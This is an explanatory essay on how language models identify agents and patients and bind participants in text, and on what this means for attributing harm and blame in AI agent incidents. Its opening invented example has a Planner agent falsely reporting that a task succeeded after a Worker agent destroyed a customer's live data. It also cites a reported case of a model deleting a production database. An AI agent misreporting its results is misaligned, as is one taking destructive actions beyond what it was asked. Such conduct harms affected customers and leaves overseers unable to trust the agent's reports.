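# Tracking who did what to whom, and how AI agents attribute harm and blame

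## The roles in an event and why they matter for blame

Attributing a harm means working out who did something, to whom, on whose instruction and with what result, and deciding how far each party is responsible for it. Courts and accident investigators have always done this, and now so do language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and can then answer questions, follow instructions and write software. Developers use them to judge whether an answer is harmful and to read through the records of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. The party under investigation is sometimes an AI agent.

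An invented accident illustrates most of the difficulties. A user asks a Planner, an AI agent that divides up work, to clear old test records from a database. The Planner tells a second AI agent, the Worker, to delete a particular table and says it holds test data. The Worker writes the command, a third AI agent called the Reviewer approves it, and the Worker runs it. The table actually held a customer's live orders. The Planner then tells the user that the old test records are gone.

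An investigator who opens the file the next morning needs to know:

- who instructed: the user asked for a clean-up of test records, and the Planner picked the table and told the Worker to delete it;
- who acted: the Worker ran the command, after the Reviewer had approved it;
- what changed: a table disappeared from the database;
- who suffered the harm: the customer, who took no part in any of this;
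- who reported it: the Planner, which had not run the command and gave a false account of the result.

Similar accidents have happened. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, describes an AI agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a closer parallel, in which the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. The Russian headline quotes the model as saying, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." But the article's summary also points to the model's unlimited permissions. Even after a sincere-sounding confession, the investigator still has to fill in the list.

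### Agent and patient

Linguists call a participant's part in an event its thematic role. The idea goes back to the Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini, but the modern discussion starts with Charles Fillmore, who in 1968 proposed at least six such roles as a common basis for all languages. *Modern Approaches to Case* (Butt, 2007) reprints his definitions. Fillmore's "Agentive" is "the typically animate perceived instigator of the action identified by the verb". His "Objective" is a catch-all, though he thought it might be limited to things that the action or state affects. The usual names today are agent, for the one who does something, and patient, for whoever or whatever undergoes it.

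These roles are easy to confuse with subject and object, which are positions in a sentence. Compare:

- The Worker deleted the table.
- The table was deleted by the Worker.

The subject changes from the Worker to the table, but the Worker is still the agent and the table is still the patient. A reader hardly needs the grammar to work this out, since tables do not delete anything. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave language models sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther". Either animal could punch the other, so a reader can tell who did it only from the word order and construction. Most sentences about AI agents working together are reversible in the same way. A Planner and a Worker can each correct the other, so the meanings of their names do not help the reader tell who corrected whom.

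Grammar also doesn't always show who did what. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues, 2023) begins with the pair "This author writes easily" and "This passage writes easily". The sentences have the same structure, but the author does the writing, while the passage is what someone writes. Readers get this right because they know what authors and passages are.

A thematic role also applies to only one event. The Planner has the agent role when it instructs the Worker, and the Worker has that role when it deletes the table. Labeling the Worker "agent" throughout omits its role as the recipient of the instruction. A speaker can also minimize the Worker's part in the deletion by saying "The Planner deleted the table using the Worker." This makes the Worker what Fillmore called the Instrumental, an inanimate force or object with a causal part in the action.

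In "The Worker deleted the customer's table", the customer has no role of its own and appears only as the table's owner. The patient, here the table, is not always the injured party, so the investigator cannot find the victim just by looking for the verb's object.

### Agents by degree

Fillmore's definitions turned out to be too vague for much practical use, as Butt recounts. Is the wind an agent when it breaks a window? Is a person who hears a noise? In 1991 the linguist David Dowty stopped looking for a boundary and described two clusters of properties instead, the "proto-roles". Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, sets them out. In plain words they are:

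| More like an agent | More like a patient |
|---|---|
| takes part by its own will | changes state |
| is sentient, or perceives something | measures out the event, as a lawn does in mowing |
| causes an event or a change in another participant | feels a causal effect from another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | stays still while another participant moves |
| exists independently of the event | does not exist independently of the event, or at all |

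A participant's role depends on what the verb guarantees about it. "Assassinate" guarantees that its subject has every agent property, so an assassin is as clear an agent as possible. "See" guarantees that its subject perceives something, but not that the subject acts deliberately or causes anything. Linguists often call this kind of subject an experiencer. A participant can also have both agent and patient properties. Someone frightened by a noise is sentient, which is agent-like, and changes state, which is patient-like.

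Dowty used the clusters to predict that the participant with the most agent properties becomes the subject and the one with the most patient properties becomes the object. Ordinary speakers' judgments broadly fit this pattern. In two experiments in *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects, and the objects as more patient-like.

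A small change of wording can change which participants have a given property. Levin discusses Dowty's example "Kim hugged Sandy", which means that Kim acted willingly but leaves open whether Sandy did. "Kim and Sandy hugged" means that both did. Someone writing an incident report faces the same choice between "the Worker deleted the table with the Reviewer's approval" and "the Worker and the Reviewer deleted the table".

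Dowty's properties are not independent of one another, since will presupposes sentience, and it is not always clear what he meant by each. Several come in pairs. If one participant causes a change, for example, another must undergo it. Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig suggested in 2000 that the agent properties in these pairs might all reduce to control over how the situation unfolds. That would be useful to an investigator, because control bears directly on who could have stopped a harm.

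Treating the agent role as a matter of degree also lets us give it to the Worker without first deciding whether the Worker has a will or feelings. The subject of "delete" must cause a change, but it need not intend the change or be sentient, since people delete things by accident and a simple script can delete a table. Dowty had already cited computers, along with intelligent animals, as a reason to treat sentience as a matter of degree.

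### Two confusing words and some machinery

"Agent" here can mean either the agent role in an event or a piece of software, an AI agent. An AI agent very often has the patient role, for instance when another program shuts it down.

The word "role" is just as ambiguous. Besides thematic roles, there are chat roles, the labels (system, user, assistant or tool) that mark where a piece of text in a conversation came from. The Planner's instruction may well reach the Worker under the label "user", although no human wrote it. The instruction then has the chat role "user", while the Planner has the thematic role of agent because it gave the instruction, and the actual user is a different party.

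The Worker in the example is a subagent, an AI agent that another AI agent starts and directs. It deletes the table with a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The transcript is the full record of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and is usually the investigator's main evidence. A reward model is used earlier, during training. Developers train it on people's preferences between answers and then use its scores to train another model. If the reward model misidentifies who hurt whom, the error can spread to the other model's behaviour.

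Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Denning and colleagues studied BERT, an early, small model with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, and a version of Llama 2 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each. An attention head is a component within a layer that carries information from some words to others, for example from "Worker" to "deleted". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the internal activity, such as who has the agent role.

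According to Denning and colleagues, simply asking the model who deleted the table would test several things at once. The model has to understand the question, and perhaps a technical word like "agent", as well as know the answer. It might also reach the right answer by a shortcut that fails on another sentence.

So a wrong verdict on the deleted table can have different causes. The model may never have represented that the Planner chose the table, may have represented it but not used it when assigning blame, or may have used it but left it out of its report. These failures look the same from outside but need different remedies. A clearer log might fix the first but would do little for the last.

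### From role to blame

Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) point out in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* that philosophers since Aristotle have defined moral agents as entities that one can hold responsible for their acts, and moral patients as entities that experience the effects and so deserve concern. These categories do not match the linguistic roles. The table has the patient role in the deletion, but it is not a moral patient because it experiences nothing. The Worker has the agent role, though whether it is a moral agent is an open question.

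Moving from the roles in an event to a judgment of blame takes several steps. The roles identify who did what. Cause concerns whether a party's act brought about the loss, and responsibility concerns how close the loss came to depending on that act (both have formal definitions). Blame also depends on what the party knew, intended and could have prevented. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) similarly starts from the general agreement that moral responsibility requires causality, some notion of blameworthiness, and intention.

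*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives the most detailed account of how people get from an event to blame. A person first notices that an event broke a norm, then asks whether some person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer weighs the reasons, and assigns minimal blame if they were good and maximum blame if they were unjustified. For an unintentional act, the observer considers whether the person or group should have prevented the event and whether they could have. People are also expected to justify blame, so someone can get away with saying "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why".

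Malle and colleagues wrote about how people blame other people, but their questions also apply to the deleted table. The Worker meant to delete the table but not to destroy a customer's orders, so the loss was unintentional and the relevant questions are about prevention. The Planner chose the table and described it wrongly. The Reviewer's whole job was to catch such errors. The Worker followed an approved instruction that contained the wrong description. Most readers would probably blame the Planner most, the Reviewer almost as much and the Worker least, unless the Worker could easily have seen the customer's name.

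Now suppose that the file contains this line:

- The Planner gave the Worker the name of the table.

A careless summary turns it into:

- The Worker gave the Planner the name of the table.

This is a role swap, in which the words stay the same but the giver and the receiver change places. In the second version, the Worker looked up the wrong table and passed it to the Planner, which relied on it. The Worker goes from last to first, while the damage, the customer and the Reviewer's approval are unchanged. The reasoning then starts from the wrong party, though every later step can be correct.

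Even when the roles aren't swapped, the way a sentence presents them can change how much people blame someone. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky had 236 students read about a Mrs. Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. Half read that "she toppled the candle" and half that "the candle toppled", with similar changes elsewhere in the story. The first group blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more ($935 against $689). In another of their studies, on a famous accident at the 2004 Super Bowl, the wording made a difference even when people also watched the video.

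Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, replicated the restaurant result in English. In Croatian they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine, so the size of the effect may depend on the language. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is only correlational. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, examined more than 22,000 accounts of personal conflicts on a forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers who got different verdicts differed in how often they cast themselves as agent or patient. The wording may sway voters, or people who behaved badly may simply be describing different events.

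The evidence for AI systems is thinner. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a "Dr. A.I." whose dangerous health advice put patients in hospital. One version described the AI as the doer and the other as an instrument. Average ratings of responsibility did not differ between the two. A finer analysis suggested that readers with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text made it the doer, and that the same wording took some responsibility off the company. If that holds up, writing "the Worker deleted the table" may shift a little blame onto the Worker.

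Some psychologists doubt that the path runs only one way. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that blame and causal reasoning may shape each other repeatedly. Someone who already dislikes the Planner may see it as more of a cause of the accident. That would complicate the psychology of judging, but it would not change the record of who instructed whom.

The thesis is that a judge, human or machine, must first identify the doer and the victim correctly to assign harm or blame reliably, however good its moral reasoning, and that even then it may go wrong at any later step.

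## Agent and patient roles in a single sentence

Suppose the file on the deleted table contains the line "The Reviewer was overruled by the Worker." A model reading it has to identify the Worker as the one who did the overruling, even though the Reviewer comes first, is the grammatical subject, and has the job of overruling others.

Researchers test this ability by examining a model's internal activity or by asking it questions. Results vary a good deal, partly because the models differ in age and the tests measure different things.

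### What word prediction alone teaches

Denning and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to capture who did what to whom. They chose four models trained only to predict words: BERT and the smallest GPT-2, which each have a little over 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 billion and 8 billion.

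For their first experiment they wrote 94 simple sentences about two people, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each:

| Variant | Wording | Who did the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | the lawyer |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | the lawyer |
| Role swap | The author saved the lawyer | the author |
| Near-synonyms, passive and role swap | The attorney was rescued by the writer | the author |

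The key comparison is between the passive and the role swap. The passive describes the same event as the original sentence in a different construction, while the role swap keeps the construction but reverses who acts on whom. If a model's hidden states reflect "who did what to whom" more than grammar, the passive should be closer to the original than the role swap is.

The researchers represented each sentence by one hidden state, which in most of the models was the one at the final full stop. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is how nearly two hidden states, treated as vectors *a* and *b*, point in the same direction. It equals *a · b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the directions are identical.

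In all four models, the role-swapped sentence, "The author saved the lawyer," resembled the original more than the passive paraphrase did. The researchers estimated that this pattern would appear in 77 to 91% of sentence sets for Llama 2 and in at least 95% for BERT, so a few odd sentences can't explain it.

People did the opposite, rating the passive as much more similar to the original than the role swap was. The team asked 120 participants to rate pairs of sentences for similarity from 1 to 100, with unrelated pairs mixed in to disguise the purpose. Ratings for the role swap did not differ reliably from those for the variant that changed everything.

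A model could encode agent and patient roles in a small part of its hidden state, where a measure of overall similarity would barely detect them. High similarity between two sentences with swapped roles is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to track who did what to whom. An invoice with the buyer and seller exchanged also looks almost identical to the correct one, yet both show clearly who owes the money.

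### Searching for the roles

The second experiment in the same study looked for such a part. It used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 50 sets of 24. Each set used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", once with the man as giver and once with the woman. Denning and colleagues count the person who gets the milk as the patient, though many linguists would call that person a recipient. No single trick works for all 12 constructions, whereas with only plain actives and passives a classifier could succeed by checking, for example, whether the nouns had changed places and whether just one sentence contained "by".

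The researchers then trained classifiers to tell, from the model's activity on two sentences, whether the same person was the giver in both. They trained each classifier on ten of the constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Classifiers that read the hidden states mostly scored below 60%. The best one, which read the fifth layer of GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%, but its score ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were in the test. This suggests it had learned features of particular constructions rather than a general signal that identifies the giver.

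Attention heads did better. The best one in BERT gave 79% accuracy, which hardly depended on how much the two constructions differed. In this head, the verb and the milk attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most constructions, wherever the giver appeared. Several other heads also carried role information.

Denning and colleagues compare these figures with 70% for people, but that number is the share of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar. Participants were not asked who gave the milk, so the comparison doesn't show that an attention head identifies roles better than a human reader. The attention analysis, which produced the study's strongest positive result, covers only BERT, a small, old model, because it needs a model in which words can attend both forwards and backwards. In the other three models, words can attend only backwards.

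Denning and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback because they were asking what a model can learn from the patterns of words alone. In such training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the ones people prefer, so it gains information of another kind. That makes sense for a study of language learning, but almost every assistant that anyone would use to judge a harm has had this further training, and the researchers acknowledge that such models may process roles differently.

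In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) examined what further training adds. They trained four very small models from scratch on Wikipedia articles, then tested them with questions about a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" They scored the answers using F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words from 0 to 100. When they kept the trained layers fixed and adjusted only the entries for individual words and a simple readout, the models scored between 36 and 45. Networks with random layers scored about 25. When they retrained the whole network on the task, the smallest model scored 45 and the largest scored 66.

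Word prediction therefore supplied part of the ability, and direct training added more, especially in the larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi also note that looking up each word separately gives the same result for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The difference has to come from relating the words to one another, which attention heads do. This fits the BERT result. Griffiths and Musolesi's questions are easier than those about lawyers and authors, though, because the meanings of the words can reveal who did what (a walk cannot take a dog).

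### Having the roles and using them

A model may identify who did what but make little use of it. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) found signs of this in three older models, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. It compared phrases such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". A model that uses the roles should give "served" a lower probability in the second phrase.

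They measured this by surprisal, the negative logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the model gives a word in its context. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. The effect of a role swap is the surprisal of "served" in the odd context minus its surprisal in the normal one. The smallest GPT-2 showed no clear effect. The other models showed one, but it was weaker than when the researchers replaced a noun, for instance by having an author hire "readers" instead of an "illustrator".

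Yet an attention head in that same small GPT-2 directed about 53% of the verb's attention to the subject and under 20% to the object, whether the subject was the waitress or the customer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model probably told the roles apart but had trouble applying them to the verb. I put less weight on the attention result than they do, because the subject is always the doer in sentences like these, so a head that only finds subjects would behave the same way. Their probes give the conclusion some further support. In RoBERTa, a probe's accuracy at telling a fitting verb from an unfitting one after a role swap reached about 90%, then dropped to about 70% in the last layers, so some of the information seems to have been lost before the output.

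People show a similar delay. According to Lee and colleagues, the brain's early electrical response to "served" is much the same whether the waitress or the customer does the serving. Roles don't affect people's expectations until a little later.

The most recent evidence comes from larger models. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,400 sentences each about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the sentence correctly identified whether a given person performed the action or was acted on about 98% of the time.

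This is far above what Denning and colleagues found in hidden states, but the test was easier because the probe was trained and tested on the same pair of people. When the researchers trained it on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, a worse-than-chance result that they attributed to how the probing was set up. Accuracy at the person's own word was between 59 and 64%. So a probe can identify the doctor as the agent very accurately without having found a general representation of the agent role.

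A probe shows only that information is present, so Dawlah and colleagues also tried removing some. In one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, they deleted ten selected directions from the hidden state at the word for the person. Accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%, but the model still matched people to professional descriptions 92% of the time. Deleting ten random directions had almost no such effect. So this model uses something in the hidden state to answer questions about roles. In the other two models, the same operation did no damage specific to roles.

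### Asking the model directly

A few years ago, chat models answered comprehension questions poorly. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) put 40 short questions to seven chat models and 400 people. One item stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, with 83%, and Llama 2 and Falcon reached 66%. People were mostly right, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

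The models' answers also varied when the researchers asked each question three times. Bard, the least consistent, gave the same answer every time for only about two thirds of the questions. Longer answers were less accurate than one-word ones. Given a prompt stating that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini answered that it could not tell whether anyone had read to Franck and listed the missing facts it would need, including what John was reading.

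Dentella and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models lacked real understanding of language. That was a strong conclusion even then, because the test sentences describe two or more events with several people, so a model could fail by mixing up the participants rather than by misreading a passive. All seven models are now out of date.

The three models that Dawlah and colleagues tested do much better on single events. The researchers asked questions such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two people. Qwen3.6-27B was right 79% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 99%. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT has had instruction tuning, which is training on examples of following requests and answering questions.

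Further training may be what was missing in the study by Denning and colleagues, turning a weak grasp of roles into a nearly perfect one, but this comparison can't establish that. The better Gemma model is also more than twice the size of the other. And a model with no practice at answering questions might represent the roles correctly and still answer badly, as Denning and colleagues warned when they chose to look at internal activity.

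In a harder test that required a linguist's analysis, Spaulding and colleagues gave models sentences with a verb and a phrase marked, and asked which role the phrase had. GPT-4o was right 88 to 94% of the time on more than 44,000 phrases, depending on how they asked the question. On a smaller set, it scored 87%, while models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored 16 to 61%, compared with 37% for the random baseline.

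They also asked the models true-or-false questions about Dowty's properties one at a time, such as whether a participant acted by its own will or changed state. The scores left out questions that human annotators had marked as not applicable. GPT-4o had F1 scores of about 80, and so did OLMo 2, a model with only 7 billion parameters that labeled just 54% of the roles correctly on the smaller set. A model can evidently judge whether someone acted willingly without being able to label their role reliably.

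GPT-4o's answers were consistent with one another in the way Dowty's theory predicts. When it described a participant as having instigated an event, it gave that participant the role that usually corresponds to the agent 90.5% of the time. Having models consider will and change of state before judging roles mostly made GPT-4o slightly worse at the task, though it helped some smaller models.

In a set of 100 errors, half of the patients that GPT-4o missed were the subjects of their sentences. In a passage about wineskins that contains "They would break", for example, it labeled the wineskins as the agent in every version of the prompt that left out Dowty's properties. Incident reports contain many sentences like this, such as "The connection dropped" and "The backup failed". A model that mistakes the subject for the agent will blame the connection or the backup, even though neither sentence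 says who or what was at fault.

In the same study, GPT-4o scored below 25% when it had to find the verb, its sense, the phrases and the roles without help. A single error at any step counted as a failure, and most errors came from the early steps, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-4o got the doer wrong three times out of four.

### The plausibility shortcut

The phrases in the larger test came from an existing collection of annotated text, and in ordinary text a reader can often guess who did what without using the grammar. If the likelier doer acted in 95 of 100 sentences, a reader who ignored grammar and always picked the likelier doer would score 95%, but would miss every sentence in which the other party acted. On a test that presents every pair of participants twice, with each as the doer once, the same reader would score 50%.

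A score of 94% on ordinary text could therefore reflect real skill at grammar or a good deal of guessing, which is why Denning and colleagues built their experiments from reversible sentences. These sentences remove the help that plausibility gives, but they don't show what a model does when plausibility strongly favors the wrong party, as it does when a Worker overrules a Reviewer.

An investigator should worry most about those sentences. Accidents often happen because somebody did something unusual, so the shortcut probably fails more often in accident files than in newspapers.

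The shortcut isn't foolish in itself. People misspeak and leave words out, so a sensible listener allows for the possibility that the speaker meant something else. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) sets out a standard way to formalize this. The probability that a speaker meant *m*, given the words *u*, is proportional to two things multiplied together:

P(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

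P(*m*) is the probability of the message *m* before the listener hears the words. P(*u* | *m*) is the probability that someone who means *m* will say *u*, allowing for slips. Many listeners who hear "the mother gave the candle the daughter" conclude that the daughter got the candle and that a "to" is missing.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that in 5,000 reports of one party overruling the other, the Reviewer actually overruled the Worker in 4,950 and the Worker overruled the Reviewer in 50. If writers accidentally swap the two names in one report out of 50, they will write "the Worker overruled the Reviewer" correctly in 49 reports and by mistake in 99. That wording is therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

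If writers make this slip only once in 1,000 reports, the same wording is correct about 91% of the time. How far to trust plausibility over wording therefore depends on how reliable the writer is, and the model in *A model of rational interlocutors* makes the calculation depend on who is speaking. A log line that software wrote automatically is very unlikely to have the names swapped by mistake, so the reader should take it literally, but should be more suspicious of a tired engineer's summary. A language model that is equally willing to reinterpret both will sometimes misread an accurate log by swapping names that were already in the right places.

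People rely on plausibility too, and it misleads them. In 2003 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira published a paper on how people misinterpret sentences, such as passives, that depart from the usual order of doer, verb and undergoer. Someone who reads "the dog was bitten by the man" too quickly may believe that the dog did the biting.

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether language models, like people, make this mistake more often when they are also doing another task. Seven models read implausible sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", along with plausible counterparts, and answered yes-or-no questions about who blended what. Each item also included two unrelated events. In one condition, the text contained no sums. In another, sums were scattered among the words and the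 model was told to ignore them. In the third, the model also had to solve the sums.

Solving the sums made GPT-4o noticeably worse on implausible sentences in four of six constructions. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed the same tendency but stayed close to 100% accuracy. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did worse when the sums were merely present, and having to solve them made no clear further difference.

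GPT-4o made frequent errors on passives. A simple explanation is that "was" and "by", the words that reverse the roles, are the easiest to skip. Without its small words and endings, "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" becomes "bartender blend cocktail", an everyday event. Likewise, the line in the file, "The Reviewer was overruled by the Worker", becomes "Reviewer overrule Worker", which is what one would expect to read.

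Emura and Sugawara included only models that already scored at least 70% on implausible sentences without any sums, and dropped constructions on which a model scored below 80%, so these results don't measure how often models misread implausible sentences in general. Every model scored below 80% on two constructions of the type "The chef sent the gift the friend", which have no preposition to mark who receives what.

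The researchers also ran the experiment on people, using only the easiest sums. They recruited 33 and kept the data of 14, which is too few for statistical tests. Without sums, participants were 95% accurate on plausible sentences and 92% accurate on implausible ones. When they had to solve sums, their accuracy fell to 82% and 75%. The same two constructions were also too hard for them. In this small sample, o4-mini interpreted the sentences more reliably than the university graduates did.

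Good models now usually identify the doer correctly in a short sentence describing one event, even when the event is absurd. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a model helping an investigator has to interpret each sentence as part of a larger task, in the middle of a long file, and the work on GPT-4o suggests that extra demands make some models more likely to fall back on what usually happens. Newer models still sometimes favour the familiar. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis that included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did not test roles directly, but it found that models often gave a well-known interpretation while overlooking changes to the wording, such as a different tense or an altered line in a famous passage.

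The wording of an investigator's question also affects accuracy. In the experiment with the sums, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more errors when the correct answer was "no", so they agreed too readily that the bartender had blended the cocktail. "Did the Reviewer overrule the Worker?" invites the same mistake, while "Who overruled whom?" doesn't suggest an answer. An investigator can also easily swap the two names in the line and ask again. If the model names the same culprit both times, it isn't basing its answer on the roles in the sentence.

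## Keeping several participants apart

Most of the file on the deleted table concerns more than one participant, as in "The Worker ran the command. The Reviewer approved it." A model can interpret both sentences correctly and still report, a few pages later, that the Reviewer ran the command and the Worker approved it. Researchers use the term "binding" for keeping each participant tied to its own actions and properties.

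Binding means matching each participant to the right act, which is separate from assigning roles within a single event. The Worker and the Reviewer both have the agent role here, each in its own event. A model that confuses them may have registered that somebody ran the command, that somebody approved it, and that both were doers, but it attaches the wrong name to each act. In the textbook comparison from vision, someone notices red, blue, a square and a circle but can't say whether the square is red.

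These errors are hard to spot because every name and act in the wrong answer appears in the file. They are also common with images, even in recent models. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on pictures showing several objects of the same kind. Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 5.79% of all questions with information that belonged to a different object of that kind, and these mistakes made up more than a quarter of its errors.

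### How a model looks up a participant

Feng and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early account of binding in text in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They found that a model adds matching vectors, which they called binding IDs, to the hidden states of a participant and its attribute. To find out what belongs to Ann, the model looks for the word whose binding ID matches hers.

Later researchers mostly took the ticket to be a position, such as "second pair in the list". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that position is only part of the answer. In their running example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers ran the model on both texts. Just before it retrieved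 the answer, they copied the hidden state at the last word of the second text into the first. The model's answer then reveals what sort of pointer the hidden state contained:

| Mechanism | What the copied state points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

Models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The positional signal is imprecise there, so it indicates a region of the list more than a single group. The other two mechanisms are more precise and compensate for much of this.

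Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of each group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers pick out. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, whose width σ is larger in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights *w* to the model's behaviour. For a small Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from position alone averaged 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely.

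The reflexive mechanism is useful because these models process text only from left to right. When a model processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so nothing stored at "Tim" can help answer "Who loves tea?" The model mainly uses the reflexive pointer for that question and the lexical one for "What does Tim love?" "Who deleted the table?" and "What did the Worker delete?" may therefore rely on partly different mechanisms, and an investigator could ask both as a quick check.

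Models can still be accurate as a list gets longer. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for a talk by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger on the same work, reports accuracy above 98% as the number of groups grew. The positional signal deteriorates, but for a while the other mechanisms compensate.

When the researchers added up to about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism also weakened, and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the very first group. They suggest this might explain why models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. A real accident file resembles the padded list more than the unpadded one, because it has a few important lines among thousands of routine ones.

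### Two participants at one word

So far each participant has had its own place in the text. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether the hidden state at a single word can hold information about two participants at once. They gave Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights, 10,000 lists of eight invented characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They trained a probe on the hidden states at the full stops and let it learn several ways of reading the same trait, which they called slots.

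At the end of a sentence about Bob, the probe identified Bob's trait almost perfectly. It also did well on the trait of Alice, the character just before him. Its accuracy dropped quickly for characters further back, except for the first in the list.

The model stores Bob's trait in a "current-entity" slot and Alice's in a "prior-entity" slot, and the probe weights for the two slots are almost uncorrelated (0.11). The hidden state can therefore contain "the current character is cool" and "the previous character is tall" without merging them into one tall, cool person.

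To test whether the model uses both slots, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists ("Alice is tall. Bob is cool.") and copied in hidden states from altered versions of each list. Copying them in at the words about Alice changes her current-entity slot, while copying them in at the words about Bob changes what the prior-entity slot holds about Alice.

| Question to the model | Effect of changing Alice's own words | Effect of changing what Bob's words hold about Alice |
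|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large | clear |
| Is anyone tall? | clear | almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | clear | none |

In another experiment, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activity. At the word "cool", they added a vector meaning roughly "the previous character is uncool", which made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits.

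The prior-entity slot thus helps the model compare neighbours and put them in order, but the model doesn't use it to answer plain factual questions. Although a probe can recover from Bob's words that Alice is tall, the model uses Alice's words when asked who is tall.

This normally does no harm, since Alice's words are still there to go back to. Trouble starts when a sentence seems to need both bindings at the same word:

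- Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

The model can't identify what Alice prepares or what Bob consumes until it reaches "food". Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 such texts and asked four questions about each. For each question, the model had to complete a phrase such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with its next word.

Guessing between food and drinks gives 50%, but a model with half the bindings missing can still score 75%. Suppose it attaches only the nearest person to each object, and so stores that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It answers the two questions about consuming correctly. It has to guess on the two about preparing and gets one right on average, for a total of three out of four.

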